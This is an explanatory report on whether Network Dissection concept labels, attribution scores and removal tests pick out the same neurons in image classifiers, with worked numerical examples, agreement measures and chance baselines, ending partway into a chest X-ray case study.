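# Do concept labels and attribution methods show that the same neurons drive a class decision?

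## What concept labels, attribution scores and removal tests measure

Image classifiers are neural networks that take a picture and output a score for each category in a fixed set. They contain thousands of internal detectors, called neurons, and much research tries to work out which neurons matter for a given answer. Concept-labelling methods attach a word such as "snow" to a neuron after comparing the places where the neuron fires with the places annotated as snow. Attribution methods estimate how much a neuron, or a region of the picture, adds to the score of one category.

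Suppose a neuron labelled "snow" fires over the white hillside in a photograph of a ski slope, and a heatmap for the category "ski resort" is brightest over the same hillside. This overlap does not establish whether the neuron drives the decision. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ask more generally whether the match between a neuron and the trees it fires on is a spurious correlation, or whether the neuron has a causal role. Answering this requires further evidence from a removal test, in which an experimenter switches the neuron off and records what happens to the output.

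### Neurons, activation maps and class scores

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each neuron in a convolutional layer applies one small filter at every position and outputs a grid of numbers, called its activation map. The numbers are high where the local pattern matches the filter and low elsewhere. Papers also call such a neuron a unit, a channel or a filter. In VGG-16, the classifier that Bau and colleagues studied in 2020, the last convolutional layer has 512 neurons, each with a 14-by-14 activation map. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) represents the output of a convolutional layer as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and the third for the neuron.

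Most of these networks pass each value through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a neuron's activation is never negative. The remaining layers combine the whole cube into the class scores. A final step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. This VGG-16 sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, including ski resorts. Its training labels name scenes, not the objects in them, so a neuron that fires on snow developed without any labels for snow.

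### How Network Dissection labels a neuron

The standard procedure for labelling neurons with concepts comes from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). It uses Broden, a dataset that merges several annotated image collections and covers about 1,200 concepts: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the annotations are masks that mark the exact pixels where a concept appears.

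1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the neuron's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions across all images. Each neuron has its own threshold, so a neuron with generally weak output counts as "firing" as often as one with strong output.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the concept masks by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values, and mark every pixel at or above the threshold.
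4. Compare the marked pixels with the mask of every concept, over the whole dataset, by intersection over union (IoU).
5. Keep the concept with the highest IoU as the neuron's label, and count the neuron as a detector only if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

Write Mₖ(x) for the pixels of image x where neuron k fires, and C(x) for the pixels annotated with concept c. Then

IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∩ C(x)| / Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∪ C(x)|

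where the bars count pixels. The sums run over the images that carry at least one annotation of the same type as c, because some source collections annotate only textures, say, and would otherwise count against every object. If a neuron fires on 400 pixels in total, snow covers 1,000, and 300 pixels belong to both, the IoU is 300 / 1,100, or about 0.27. The result is one number for the whole dataset. A label of "snow" therefore describes the neuron's habits across thousands of images and guarantees nothing about the photograph at hand.

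A cut-off of 0.04 looks very low, partly because two areas of unequal size cannot have an IoU above the smaller divided by the larger. If a neuron fires on 0.5% of pixels and a concept covers 5% of them, the neuron scores at most 0.1, even if it fires only inside the concept. The cut-off is also a convention. Bau and colleagues, who wanted to compare networks, reported that other values change how many neurons count as detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable. That is less reassuring for anyone studying one particular neuron, because whether it counts as a detector can depend on the cut-off.

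In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues changed two settings. They lowered the firing threshold so that each neuron counts as firing at the top 1% of positions, which roughly doubles the ceiling just described for a concept larger than the firing area. They also took the concept masks from a separate segmentation network and scored each neuron against 1,825 concepts. They kept the 4% cut-off for listing which concepts the neurons match. The segmentation network is itself far from exact, with a mean IoU of 23.4% on objects, so some of the mismatch between a neuron and a concept comes from errors in the masks. A neuron with a low IoU can still be a usable detector. One neuron labelled "airplane" had an IoU of only 9.0%, but a simple threshold on its peak activation separated airplane classes from other objects in ImageNet, a different image collection, with 85.6% balanced accuracy (50% is chance).

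The procedure is old for this field but still used. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, describe the 0.5% threshold as the common choice. They give an algorithm guaranteed to find the best-fitting label when labels may be logical combinations of concepts, an extension that Mu and Andreas introduced in 2020. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) uses Network Dissection as a baseline for labelling neurons in a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

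IoU has lasted for good reason, since it is a sound measure of fit between a neuron and a description of its inputs. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 ways of scoring this fit, using the example of a neuron that fires only on dogs and cats, and on all of them. The share of firing images that contain the concept gives "animal" the same score as "pet", while the share of concept images on which the neuron fires gives "dog" the same score as "pet". Only "pet" gets a perfect IoU score. IoU was also one of five measures that reliably dropped when the researchers deleted half of a concept's correct annotations or added as many false ones. Oikarinen and colleagues state explicitly that they are evaluating the path from the input to the neuron's activation.

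### The label makes no reference to a class decision

The IoU formula doesn't include a class score, and Network Dissection needs only a forward pass up to the layer under study. An engineer could delete the later layers of the ski-resort classifier, or retrain them to tell summer from winter while freezing the earlier ones. Every neuron in the dissected layer would keep its label, even though the network would no longer use the neuron's output in the same way.

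A 2017 experiment by Bau and colleagues supports the same point. They took the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and applied a random rotation, which replaces each neuron with a mixture of all of them. The number of distinct concepts with a matching detector fell by 80%. The layer lost no information, since a later stage can undo the rotation exactly and return the same class scores. They concluded that interpretability, in their sense, neither results from a layer's ability to distinguish classes nor is required for it, and has to be measured separately. The snow neuron's label is therefore not evidence that the "ski resort" score depends on that neuron either strongly or weakly.

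### Attribution scores for single neurons

Attribution starts from the class score and works backwards. Its basic quantity is the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes when a neuron's activation rises slightly. The simplest attribution score multiplies the two. With y for the class score and Aₖ(i, j) for the activation of neuron k at position (i, j),

gradient times activation = Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) · ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

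where the sum over positions gives one number per neuron. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses this estimate and calls it a linear approximation. If the later layers do nothing but add up weighted activations, the approximation is exact. Real networks bend, and then it can fail in both directions.

Multiplying a neuron's activation by its gradient can give a score that understates or overstates the neuron's contribution to an output. If a neuron with an activation of 2 feeds a stage that passes its input on but caps it at 1, the output is 1, and all of it comes from the neuron. But a small change in the activation doesn't affect the output, because the input is already above the cap, so the gradient and the score are both zero. If the stage instead passes on only the excess above 1, an activation of 1.1 produces an output of 0.1. The gradient is then 1, so the score is 1.1, eleven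 times the output.

Integrated gradients deal with this by adding up gradients along a path. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the method for input pixels: begin at an uninformative baseline, typically a black image, move in a straight line to the real image, and accumulate the gradients on the way. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, carried the idea to hidden neurons under the name conductance. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, then proved that conductance equals integrated gradients computed directly on the hidden layer. If t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image, and aₖ is the neuron's activation at a given position,

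integrated gradients = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂aₖ) · (daₖ/dt) dt

In practice, a program moves from one image to the other in steps. At each step it multiplies the current gradient by the change in activation, and it adds up the products. In the capped example, the activation rises from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the rise and 0 afterwards, so the score is correctly 1. In the other example, the gradient is 0 until the activation passes 1, and the score is 0.1.

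The method also satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores of all neurons in a layer add up to the difference between the class score for the real image and the class score for the baseline. Each neuron's score can therefore be read as its share of that difference. These shares depend on the chosen baseline, and a black image may be an awkward choice when the concept is snow.

Unlike activations after a ReLU, attribution scores can be negative. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) computed integrated gradients for the neurons of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They summed these over positions to get one value per neuron and image. They point out that a highly active neuron can inhibit the output. The snow neuron could fire strongly on the hillside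 and lower the score for "ski resort", perhaps because its firing is better evidence for "glacier".

### Heatmaps, and why they do not single out a neuron

The other product of attribution is a heatmap over the image. The most familiar method for convolutional networks is Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. It works on the activation maps of one layer, usually the last convolutional one, in two steps. First it gives each neuron a weight, the gradient of the class score averaged over all Z positions of that neuron's map:

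wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Then it multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together, and sets negative totals to zero:

heatmap(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j) )

The class score here is the one before the softmax. Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU to keep only regions that count in favour of the class, because they found that maps made without it sometimes highlighted more than the desired class. The resulting map is coarse (14 by 14 cells for VGG-16), and software stretches it over the photograph.

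The second formula sums over every neuron k in the layer. A bright cell means that the weighted total at that position is high, and many different sets of neurons can produce the same total. Suppose that at one hillside cell the snow neuron has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0, while another neuron has an activation of 3 and a weight of 2. The heatmap value is 6, and the snow neuron supplies none of it. If the snow neuron's weight is −0.5 instead, the value is 3.5, which is still bright, even though the neuron now counts against "ski resort". In both cases the snow neuron fires where the heatmap is bright. The inference in the opening example therefore does not hold, because a neuron that fires at a bright spot may contribute positively, negatively or not at all.

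Attribution methods compute neuron scores and heatmaps from the same table of terms, which has a row for each neuron and a column for each position. Adding along a row gives the neuron's score, and adding down a column gives the heat at that position. This relation is exact for networks that average each activation map into a single number and then take a weighted sum, the design for which Grad-CAM's predecessor, CAM, was built. It holds roughly in other networks, because Grad-CAM replaces the gradient at each position with an average. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* points out that heatmaps combine all the neurons, so a reader cannot tell which ones contributed most at a position. Neuron scores combine all the positions, so they don't show where a neuron contributed.

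Researchers have tended to develop the two outputs separately. In *Building Bridges, Not Walls*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) classify them as feature attribution, which concerns the input, and component attribution, which concerns a model's internal parts. They argue that the split has left the field with fragmented methods and terms. The word "attribution" in a paper's title can refer to either kind.

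### The removal test

A removal test, also called an ablation, disables a neuron and measures the difference this makes. Bau and colleagues (2020) forced the neuron to output zero for every image and left the rest of the network unchanged, without retraining it. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, set the neuron's incoming weights and bias to zero, which has the same effect. If the network were retrained, it could learn to do without the neuron, and the test would then measure how replaceable the neuron is.

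For a single image, a removal test can measure the change in the class score. Over many images, it usually measures the change in accuracy, and Zhou and colleagues distinguish the overall drop from the drop for each class. With equally many test images per class, the overall drop is the average of the drops for each class. In a network with 365 classes, if removing a neuron lowers accuracy by 36.5 percentage points for one class and leaves the others unchanged, overall accuracy falls by 0.1 points. Someone looking only at the overall figure would call that neuron unimportant. A neuron can also affect a class score without affecting the decision. If it adds the same amount to every class score, it contributes to "ski resort" but has no influence on which class scores highest. For that reason, Shrikumar and colleagues subtracted the average contribution across classes before they compared scores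 with removals.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested how well attribution scores predict the effect of removing neurons, using 100 ImageNet images and the classifier GoogLeNet. For each image and scoring method, they removed the ten highest-scoring neurons one at a time and correlated the scores with the resulting drops in the class score. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for plain activation. How strongly a neuron fired barely predicted the effect of removing it, and concept labels take only firing into account. The gap between gradient times activation and conductance means less than it seems to, because removing one neuron at a time is close to computing a gradient with a large step, which favors gradient times activation. Dhamdhere and colleagues warn of this bias.

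Removal tests have their own weakness, because the neuron's activation has to be replaced with some other value. Zero is the usual choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, points out that zero is not inherently neutral for a component. The common alternatives are the neuron's average activation and its activation on a different, randomly chosen input. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) explain that a replacement can hurt performance in two ways. It deletes the information the component carried, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It may also insert false information, which they call spoofing, and push later layers into states that never occurred in training. To reduce this second effect, they searched for the constant that lowers performance the least. On a name-completion task in the small language model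 GPT-2, the median component's performance loss with that constant was 11.1% of the loss with zero.

When many components are removed, the result can depend on what replaces them. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports an experiment on transformer language models that kept a small set of components and replaced all the others. 33% of predictions stayed the same when the replacement was zero, and 3% when it came from other inputs. The problem is probably milder for image classifiers with ReLU, where a neuron normally outputs zero when its pattern is absent, but it still exists. If a snow neuron is set to zero on an image of an obviously white hillside while its neighbours fire as usual, the later layers receive a combination of activations that may never have occurred in training.

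### Why an IoU is a correlation and a removal is an intervention

To compute the IoU, the experimenter runs images through the network without changing it and measures how much the regions where a neuron is active overlap with the regions that contain a concept. A removal test changes the neuron's activation while keeping the image, the weights and the layer's other activations fixed. If the class score changes, the change to the neuron must have caused it.

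Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, relate this difference to the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations, meaning whether A correlates with B. The next covers interventions, meaning whether changing A changes B. The top rung covers counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues find that papers on language models often break this rule by describing associations in causal terms.

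Photographs of ski resorts contain snow, but also pine trees, chairlifts and people in bright jackets. A network could base its "ski resort" score entirely on the chairlifts. The snow neuron would still fire on nearly every ski-resort photograph, its label would still be right, and its activation would still correlate with the class score, because snow and chairlifts appear in the same photographs. Observing more activations can't distinguish this case from one in which the score depends on the neuron, but setting the neuron to zero and checking whether the score changes can.

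Attribution scores fall between concept labels and removal tests. A gradient gives the effect of an infinitely small change to a neuron, and it is calculated from the network's own equations instead of from patterns in the data. Removing the neuron is a much larger change, so using the gradient to estimate its effect requires extrapolation. Li and Janson call gradient-based importance inherently local for this reason, even when it is averaged over many inputs, and in a strongly nonlinear network it can misjudge a component's overall importance. An attribution score is best read as a prediction about an intervention, which a removal test can check.

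Intervening on a neuron also doesn't confirm its label. *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), distinguishes methods that match a neuron to a concept by similarity from methods that look for a causal link. Its main example of the first kind is Network Dissection. Causal methods either change the input, for instance by removing the concept, and measure the neuron, or change the neuron and measure the output. Removal tests do the latter. If zeroing the snow neuron ruins the recognition of ski resorts, then the network depends on that neuron to recognize them. That it does so because the neuron detects snow is still an inference from the label, and an IoU a little above 0.04 doesn't rule out that the neuron is passing on something else.

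## Three kinds of agreement and how to measure them

A reported "overlap" between a concept label and an attribution method can refer to neurons, places in the image, or effects on the class score.

Neuron overlap is the extent to which two methods pick out the same neurons. If the twenty neurons with the highest IoU for "snow" are also the twenty with the highest attribution scores for "ski resort", neuron overlap is complete. Spatial overlap is the extent to which two methods mark the same image positions. A neuron's activation map, a concept mask and a heatmap can all cover the same hillside, regardless of which neurons contributed to the heatmap. Two methods agree about causal role when the effect that one predicts for a neuron matches the effect measured by a removal test, in both direction and size. A concept label doesn't predict an effect on any class score, so a label alone can't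 be checked against a removal test.

High agreement in one sense can occur with low agreement in another. For example, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studies circuits, the sub-networks of a language model that researchers identify as responsible for a task. It measures separately which connections two circuits share and whether they produce equivalent outputs. Circuits extracted from different bands of inputs had different connections but were largely interchangeable in function. The reverse case, perfect overlap with different causal roles, is easy to construct.

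### Four neurons and one class score

Take a classifier whose last layer has four neurons, each with a 4-by-4 activation map. The score for "dog" is a weighted sum of the neurons' mean activations. This is essentially the design for which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the CAM heatmap. In the image, a dog covers four cells, grass covers another four, and the remaining eight are empty. Neurons 1, 2 and 4 take the value 4 on the dog cells and 0 elsewhere. Neuron 3 takes the value 4 on the grass cells and 0 elsewhere. Every neuron then has a mean activation of (4 × 4)/16 = 1. The weights are 0, 2, 1 and −0.5, in order, so

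score = 0·1 + 2·1 + 1·1 − 0.5·1 = 2.5

The heatmap at a cell is the weighted sum of the activations at that cell:

dog cell: 0·4 + 2·4 − 0.5·4 = 6

grass cell: 1·4 = 4

The average of the heatmap over all 16 cells is (4·6 + 4·4)/16 = 2.5, which equals the class score. The heatmap therefore shows exactly where the score comes from. Grad-CAM would produce the same map divided by 16, because raising one cell of a neuron by 1 raises its mean by only 1/16.

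To turn the heatmap into a region, keep its four hottest cells. These are the dog cells.

| Neuron | Fires on | Weight | IoU with dog mask | IoU with heatmap region | Contribution | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | dog | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | grass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | dog | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 3.0 |

Neurons 1, 2 and 4 have identical activation maps, so comparing those maps with masks or heatmaps can't tell them apart. But removing neuron 1 has no effect, removing neuron 2 eliminates most of the dog score, and removing neuron 4 raises it. Neuron 3 contributes 1 of the 2.5 points even though it doesn't overlap with the dog or the hottest region of the heatmap, so a search limited to that region would miss it.

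Neuron 3's IoU of zero depends on the threshold. To draw boxes around objects, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues started from all positions above 20% of the heatmap's maximum. Here that cut-off is 1.2, so the region grows to eight cells, including the grass cells. With this looser threshold, each of the four neurons has an IoU of 4/8 = 0.5 with the region, so spatial overlap no longer distinguishes them.

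Real heatmaps have faults, and some even highlight regions the model cannot use. In this example every heatmap is correct, but the fact that a neuron fires where the heat is still doesn't show that it produces the heat.

### Measures of neuron overlap

The simplest measure takes the k highest-ranking neurons from each method and counts the shared members. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, call the shared fraction feature agreement. They defined it for input features, but it works equally well for neurons. With A and B for the two lists,

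feature agreement = |A ∩ B| / k

The Jaccard index divides by the size of the combined list instead:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index is the IoU formula applied to neurons instead of pixels. For two lists of length k that share s members, it equals s/(2k − s). Two top-20 lists with ten members in common have a feature agreement of 50% but a Jaccard index of 0.33, so figures from different papers are directly comparable only if they use the same measure.

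Both measures ignore order within the lists. Spearman's rank correlation uses the order of all N neurons:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (N(N² − 1))

where d is the difference between a neuron's two ranks. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones, with 0 for unrelated rankings. Its weakness is that it gives the hundreds of neurons that hardly matter the same say as the few that do. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, ran into this with GPT-2 small. They compared two quick gradient-based scores for the model's 32,491 connections with the measured effect of intervening on each one. Over the whole list, the plain gradient score had the better rank correlation with the measured effects. Among the top 50 or so, the score based on integrated gradients generally agreed better, and it also led to circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour more closely.

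Sign has to be considered separately. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about what counts as disagreement between two explanations. Of these, 21 named different top features, 19 a different sign, and 18 a different order, and 24 said that the raw values from different methods aren't comparable. A concept label has no sign for an attribution score to match, because IoU is never negative. Ranking attribution scores by absolute value, the convention that *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes, also ignores their sign. Neuron 4 would rank above neuron 1 as a "dog" neuron, even though neuron 4 counts against the class.

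In the four-neuron network, the top three neurons by IoU with the dog mask are 1, 2 and 4, and the top three by absolute contribution are 2, 3 and 4. The lists share two neurons, for a feature agreement of 67% and a Jaccard index of 0.5. These are the lowest possible scores, because any two lists of three from a pool of four must share at least two. The rank correlation, with average ranks for ties, is −0.26.

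### What unrelated lists have in common

The same check applies to larger layers. If two lists of k neurons are drawn at random from a layer of N, each neuron in one list has a k/N chance of appearing in the other, so the expected number of shared neurons is k²/N. For top-20 lists from a layer of 512, that is 400/512, or 0.78. The number of shared neurons follows a hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. About 44% of random pairs of lists share no neurons, and about 0.6% share four or more. Hanna and colleagues used this distribution to test whether overlaps between circuits were statistically significant.

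Cohen's kappa builds the correction into the measure, by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing by the most that chance leaves available. For two lists of equal length it reduces to

κ = (s/k − k/N) / (1 − k/N)

so two top-20 lists that share ten of 512 neurons have a kappa of 0.48.

Overlap can be well above chance and still be small. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched GPT-2 small for the circuit behind one name-completion task, using thousands of combinations of settings already used in published work. The mean Jaccard index between two resulting circuits was 0.14, about 45 times the chance level for circuits of the median size. Yet the median pair shared only 4% of its connections, and of the two most common conclusions, one placed the behaviour in the early layers and the other in the late layers. "Beating chance at this scale is not evidence of much,"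 Mahale writes. When short lists are drawn from a huge pool, chance overlap is so close to zero that almost any regularity exceeds it.

Random lists are also the wrong comparison when both methods favour the same kind of neuron. Suppose 100 of the 512 neurons respond strongly to outdoor photographs, and each method picks its 20 neurons from those 100. If the picks are otherwise unrelated, the lists share 20 × 20/100 = 4 neurons on average. Compared with random lists drawn from the full layer, four shared neurons would seem to be a one-in-180 event. Attribution could plausibly favour strongly active neurons, since gradient times activation grows with activation. Network Dissection guards against this bias in labelling by setting a separate threshold for each neuron, whereas a common threshold would favour the strongly active ones.

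When top-20 lists are drawn from a whole network, a shared bias towards one layer can also inflate their overlap. VGG-16 has 4,224 convolutional neurons, so two random top-20 lists share 0.09 neurons on average. If both lists come from the same layer of 512, the average rises to 0.78 without any agreement about particular neurons. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) found layer biases in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. Without rescaling, weight size and the absolute value of gradient times activation both ranked neurons in the first layers higher, while mean activation ranked those in the middle layers higher. In a VGG-16 adapted to recognise 200 bird species, the gradient-based score had a rank correlation with removal effects of 0.73 within layers and 0.14 across the network. Rescaling the scores within each layer raised the correlation across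 the network to 0.73. A comparison of two methods should therefore stay within one layer or correct for the layer.

A better baseline is how much a list overlaps with lists for unrelated classes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that overlap between tasks can be high in language models. In the Gemma-2 models, the large components selected for any two tasks by a method based on integrated gradients had a Jaccard index between 0.62 and 1.00. The selections for Boolean logic and name completion were identical. For single neurons, the index was at most 0.19, except between two closely related question-answering tasks. For the ski-resort classifier, the equivalent check is to compare the "snow" list with the attribution list for "kitchen". If they overlap as much as the "snow" and "ski resort" lists do, both lists are probably picking up neurons that matter for nearly everything.

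An untrained network provides another baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found regions of a dead salmon's brain that were "predictive" of human emotions. Interpretability methods likewise return plausible explanations for networks with random weights. Correcting for the number of tests removes some of these explanations. This matters for concept labels because Network Dissection picks the best of about 1,200 concepts for every neuron. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomised network. If labels and attribution scores share five of twenty neurons both before and after training, that overlap is not evidence of what the network learned.

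Spatial overlap needs its own baseline because activation maps and masks form connected patches. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, tried shuffling a concept's values across grid points. Every concept easily beat its shuffled version, because the real maps are smooth and shuffling destroys that smoothness. The study instead required a result to exceed the 95th percentile of results from untrained networks and networks trained on other equations. The subject of a photograph often sits near the middle, so a comparable test for photographs would measure how much the snow neuron's map overlaps with heatmaps for other classes or from other photographs.

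### How far neuron rankings agree in practice

In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) compared six methods that rank neurons by their association with a concept, such as a part of speech. They used three language models with 768 neurons per layer. For each method, they took the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons and computed the average Jaccard index with the other methods' lists. In BERT, random selection scored 0.021, ranking by IoU scored 0.156, and Probeless scored highest at 0.269. Probeless subtracts a neuron's mean activation on other words from its mean activation on words that carry the concept.

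Similar methods didn't always pick similar neurons. Probeless and IoU both work directly from activations but shared at most 30% of their picks, while Probeless shared up to 66% with a method that trains a classifier. Fan and colleagues suggest that IoU may select neurons whose activations exceed the threshold regardless of the concept. All six methods start from a concept, so the study measures agreement among labelling methods and doesn't test how well any of them matches an attribution score for an output.

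Fan and colleagues propose that neurons found by several methods are more informative than others, but warn that methods that always give nearly identical rankings can form a "lobby" and outvote a better method. *Convolution-Weight-Distribution Assumption* (2020) gives an example from pruning, the removal of channels to make a network smaller. It proves, under an assumption about how the weights are distributed, that many scores based on the size of a channel's weights produce almost the same ranking. Agreement among five such scores is therefore little more evidence than one score alone. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), disagreement is informative only when the methods are meant to compute the same quantity. Concept labels and attribution scores are meant to measure different things, so a mismatch between them needn't mean that either is wrong.

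How well a neuron's score agrees with removal tests varies a good deal between networks. In the bird classifier of Molchanov and colleagues, a neuron's mean activation had a rank correlation of 0.56 with its removal effect within layers. In AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.09. The absolute value of gradient times activation had a higher correlation in both networks, at 0.73 and 0.58. The size of a neuron's weights had a correlation of 0.27 in the bird classifier and 0.57 in AlexNet, the opposite pattern to mean activation. Mean activation and weight size are easy to compute, but neither is a dependable substitute for a removal test.

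The most recent direct comparison is *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), in which Chen, Yin and colleagues tested the small convolutional classifier LeNet-5 and the larger ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Their "neurons" are single weights (individual connections), whereas a neuron elsewhere in this report has many weights. They ranked all the weights by absolute value, then ranked them again by how much test accuracy changed when each weight alone was set to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings shared at most about 25% of their weights on the standard image collections CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, and 42% for LeNet on images of futures price charts.

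Unrelated rankings would share 10% of their top tenths, so large weights were somewhat more likely than others to be critical, but most were not among the critical tenth. The true overlap may be higher, because noise in a ranking pushes the overlap towards 10%, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing one weight in a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise. They give no estimates of variance. Their figures for the lower tenths are hard to interpret, because the published formula would make the ten values average 100%, but those for the price charts average about 13%. This problem does not affect the main result, because in the top tenth the formula reduces to ordinary feature agreement.

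The same study found a much stronger effect for large weights as a group. Adding a fixed amount to every weight in the largest tenth of ResNet-18's weights cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 points for a random tenth. A set of weights can apparently matter a lot even when the rankings of individual weights barely match. Chen and colleagues didn't test concept labels or attribution scores, so the study is relevant here only by analogy. Weight size is a plausible sign of importance that can be measured without intervening on the network, but it was a poor guide to which individual weights were critical.

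Hanna and colleagues tested the link between overlap and causal role more directly. They took the circuit for one language task, ran it on another, and replaced the activations outside the circuit with those from a different input. They measured the circuit's faithfulness by how much of the model's behaviour remained. Across pairs of tasks, the overlap between two circuits' components had a correlation of 0.86 with this faithfulness, so overlap is informative. However, much of the correlation comes from pairs with very high or very low values. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a thing's category had a Jaccard index of 0.58. Relative to each task's own circuit, the category circuit recovered 61% of normal performance on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit recovered only 20% on the category task. The Jaccard index is symmetric, so it can't represent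 this difference. It also counts every shared component equally, although a single connection near the input was essential for several tasks.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Call a neuron a bystander if it fires in the right places but has no effect on the class score, and a driver if it has a substantial effect. Observing agreement changes the odds between the two according to Bayes' rule:

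odds of driver after agreement = odds before × P(agreement | driver) / P(agreement | bystander)

Suppose one in ten neurons is a driver, so the odds are 1 to 9, and 90% of drivers show high spatial overlap with the heatmap. If 60% of bystanders also show it, the fraction is 90/60 = 1.5, and the probability that an overlapping neuron is a driver rises from 10% to 14%. If only 3% of bystanders show it, the fraction is 90/3 = 30, and the probability rises to 77%. The evidence is stronger in the second case because fewer bystanders overlap with the heatmap, while the rate for drivers is the same.

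Bystander neurons can easily overlap with the heatmap. In the four-neuron network, neuron 1 has a perfect IoU with the heatmap because neuron 2 fires on the same cells and produces the heat there. Whenever several neurons respond to the same object and one of them drives the class score, the others overlap with the heatmap too. The fraction is then close to 1, and raising the IoU from 0.5 to 0.9 doesn't help distinguish the neurons if it rises for all of them.

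A bystander is less likely to produce neuron overlap, at least with a good attribution method. Gradient times activation gives neuron 1 a score of exactly zero, so it would never reach the top of an attribution list. But the attribution score alone excludes it. Finding that the same neuron also has the label "dog" adds nothing to the calculation, since the label doesn't depend on the weight. The label can add something only through a general expectation that classifiers tend to use dog detectors to recognise dogs. That expectation is reasonable, but assuming it would make the argument circular, because it is the claim in question.

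Agreement is even weaker evidence if someone has aimed for it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes consensus between explanations as a training objective. Agreement in a network trained that way comes partly from the training, so it isn't an independent check. Choosing a heatmap threshold or list length after seeing which value gives the best match has a similar but smaller effect.

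Predicting what happens when a neuron is removed is a more demanding test. If an attribution method puts neuron 2's contribution at 2, removing neuron 2 should lower the score from 2.5 to 0.5. Removing a neuron that has no effect would leave the score at 2.5, so a fall of the predicted size is very strong evidence that neuron 2 affects the score. If the score doesn't fall, the result is less conclusive in a real network, because another neuron may compensate for the loss.

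## Reading labels and attribution scores together in X-ray, graph and image classifiers

Few researchers have given the same neurons in a network both concept labels and attribution scores. Khakzar and colleagues (2021) did so for chest X-rays in *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*. They argued that heatmaps show which regions matter to a diagnosis model but not what those regions mean medically. Their alternative, semantic attribution, finds the neurons that contribute most to a prediction and looks up their concept labels.

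### The "consolidation" neurons of a COVID-19 model

Khakzar and colleagues trained two versions of DenseNet-121, a convolutional network in which layers receive the outputs of earlier layers as well as the one just before them. They trained the first to recognise the findings recorded in CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. The second is a regression model trained on BrixIA, a collection of COVID-19 X-rays with severity scores, and it outputs a single number instead of a score for each class.

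They labelled the neurons by their IoU with 14 concepts annotated in two further collections, NIH ChestX-ray8 and Covid-CXR. They used Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04 but computed the IoU only on images that contain the concept, which makes the cut-off easier to pass. One concept is consolidation, lung tissue whose air spaces have filled with fluid or other material. Suppose a neuron has an IoU of 300/1,100, or 0.27, on X-rays with consolidation. If it also fires on 7,000 pixels in X-rays without consolidation, counting those would lower the IoU to 300/8,100, or 0.037, and the neuron would lose its label. A neuron that responds to any whitish patch of lung could therefore be labelled a consolidation detector.

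For the attribution score, they computed integrated gradients at every position of a neuron's activation map and added up the absolute values:

score(k) = Σᵢⱼ |IGₖ(i, j)|

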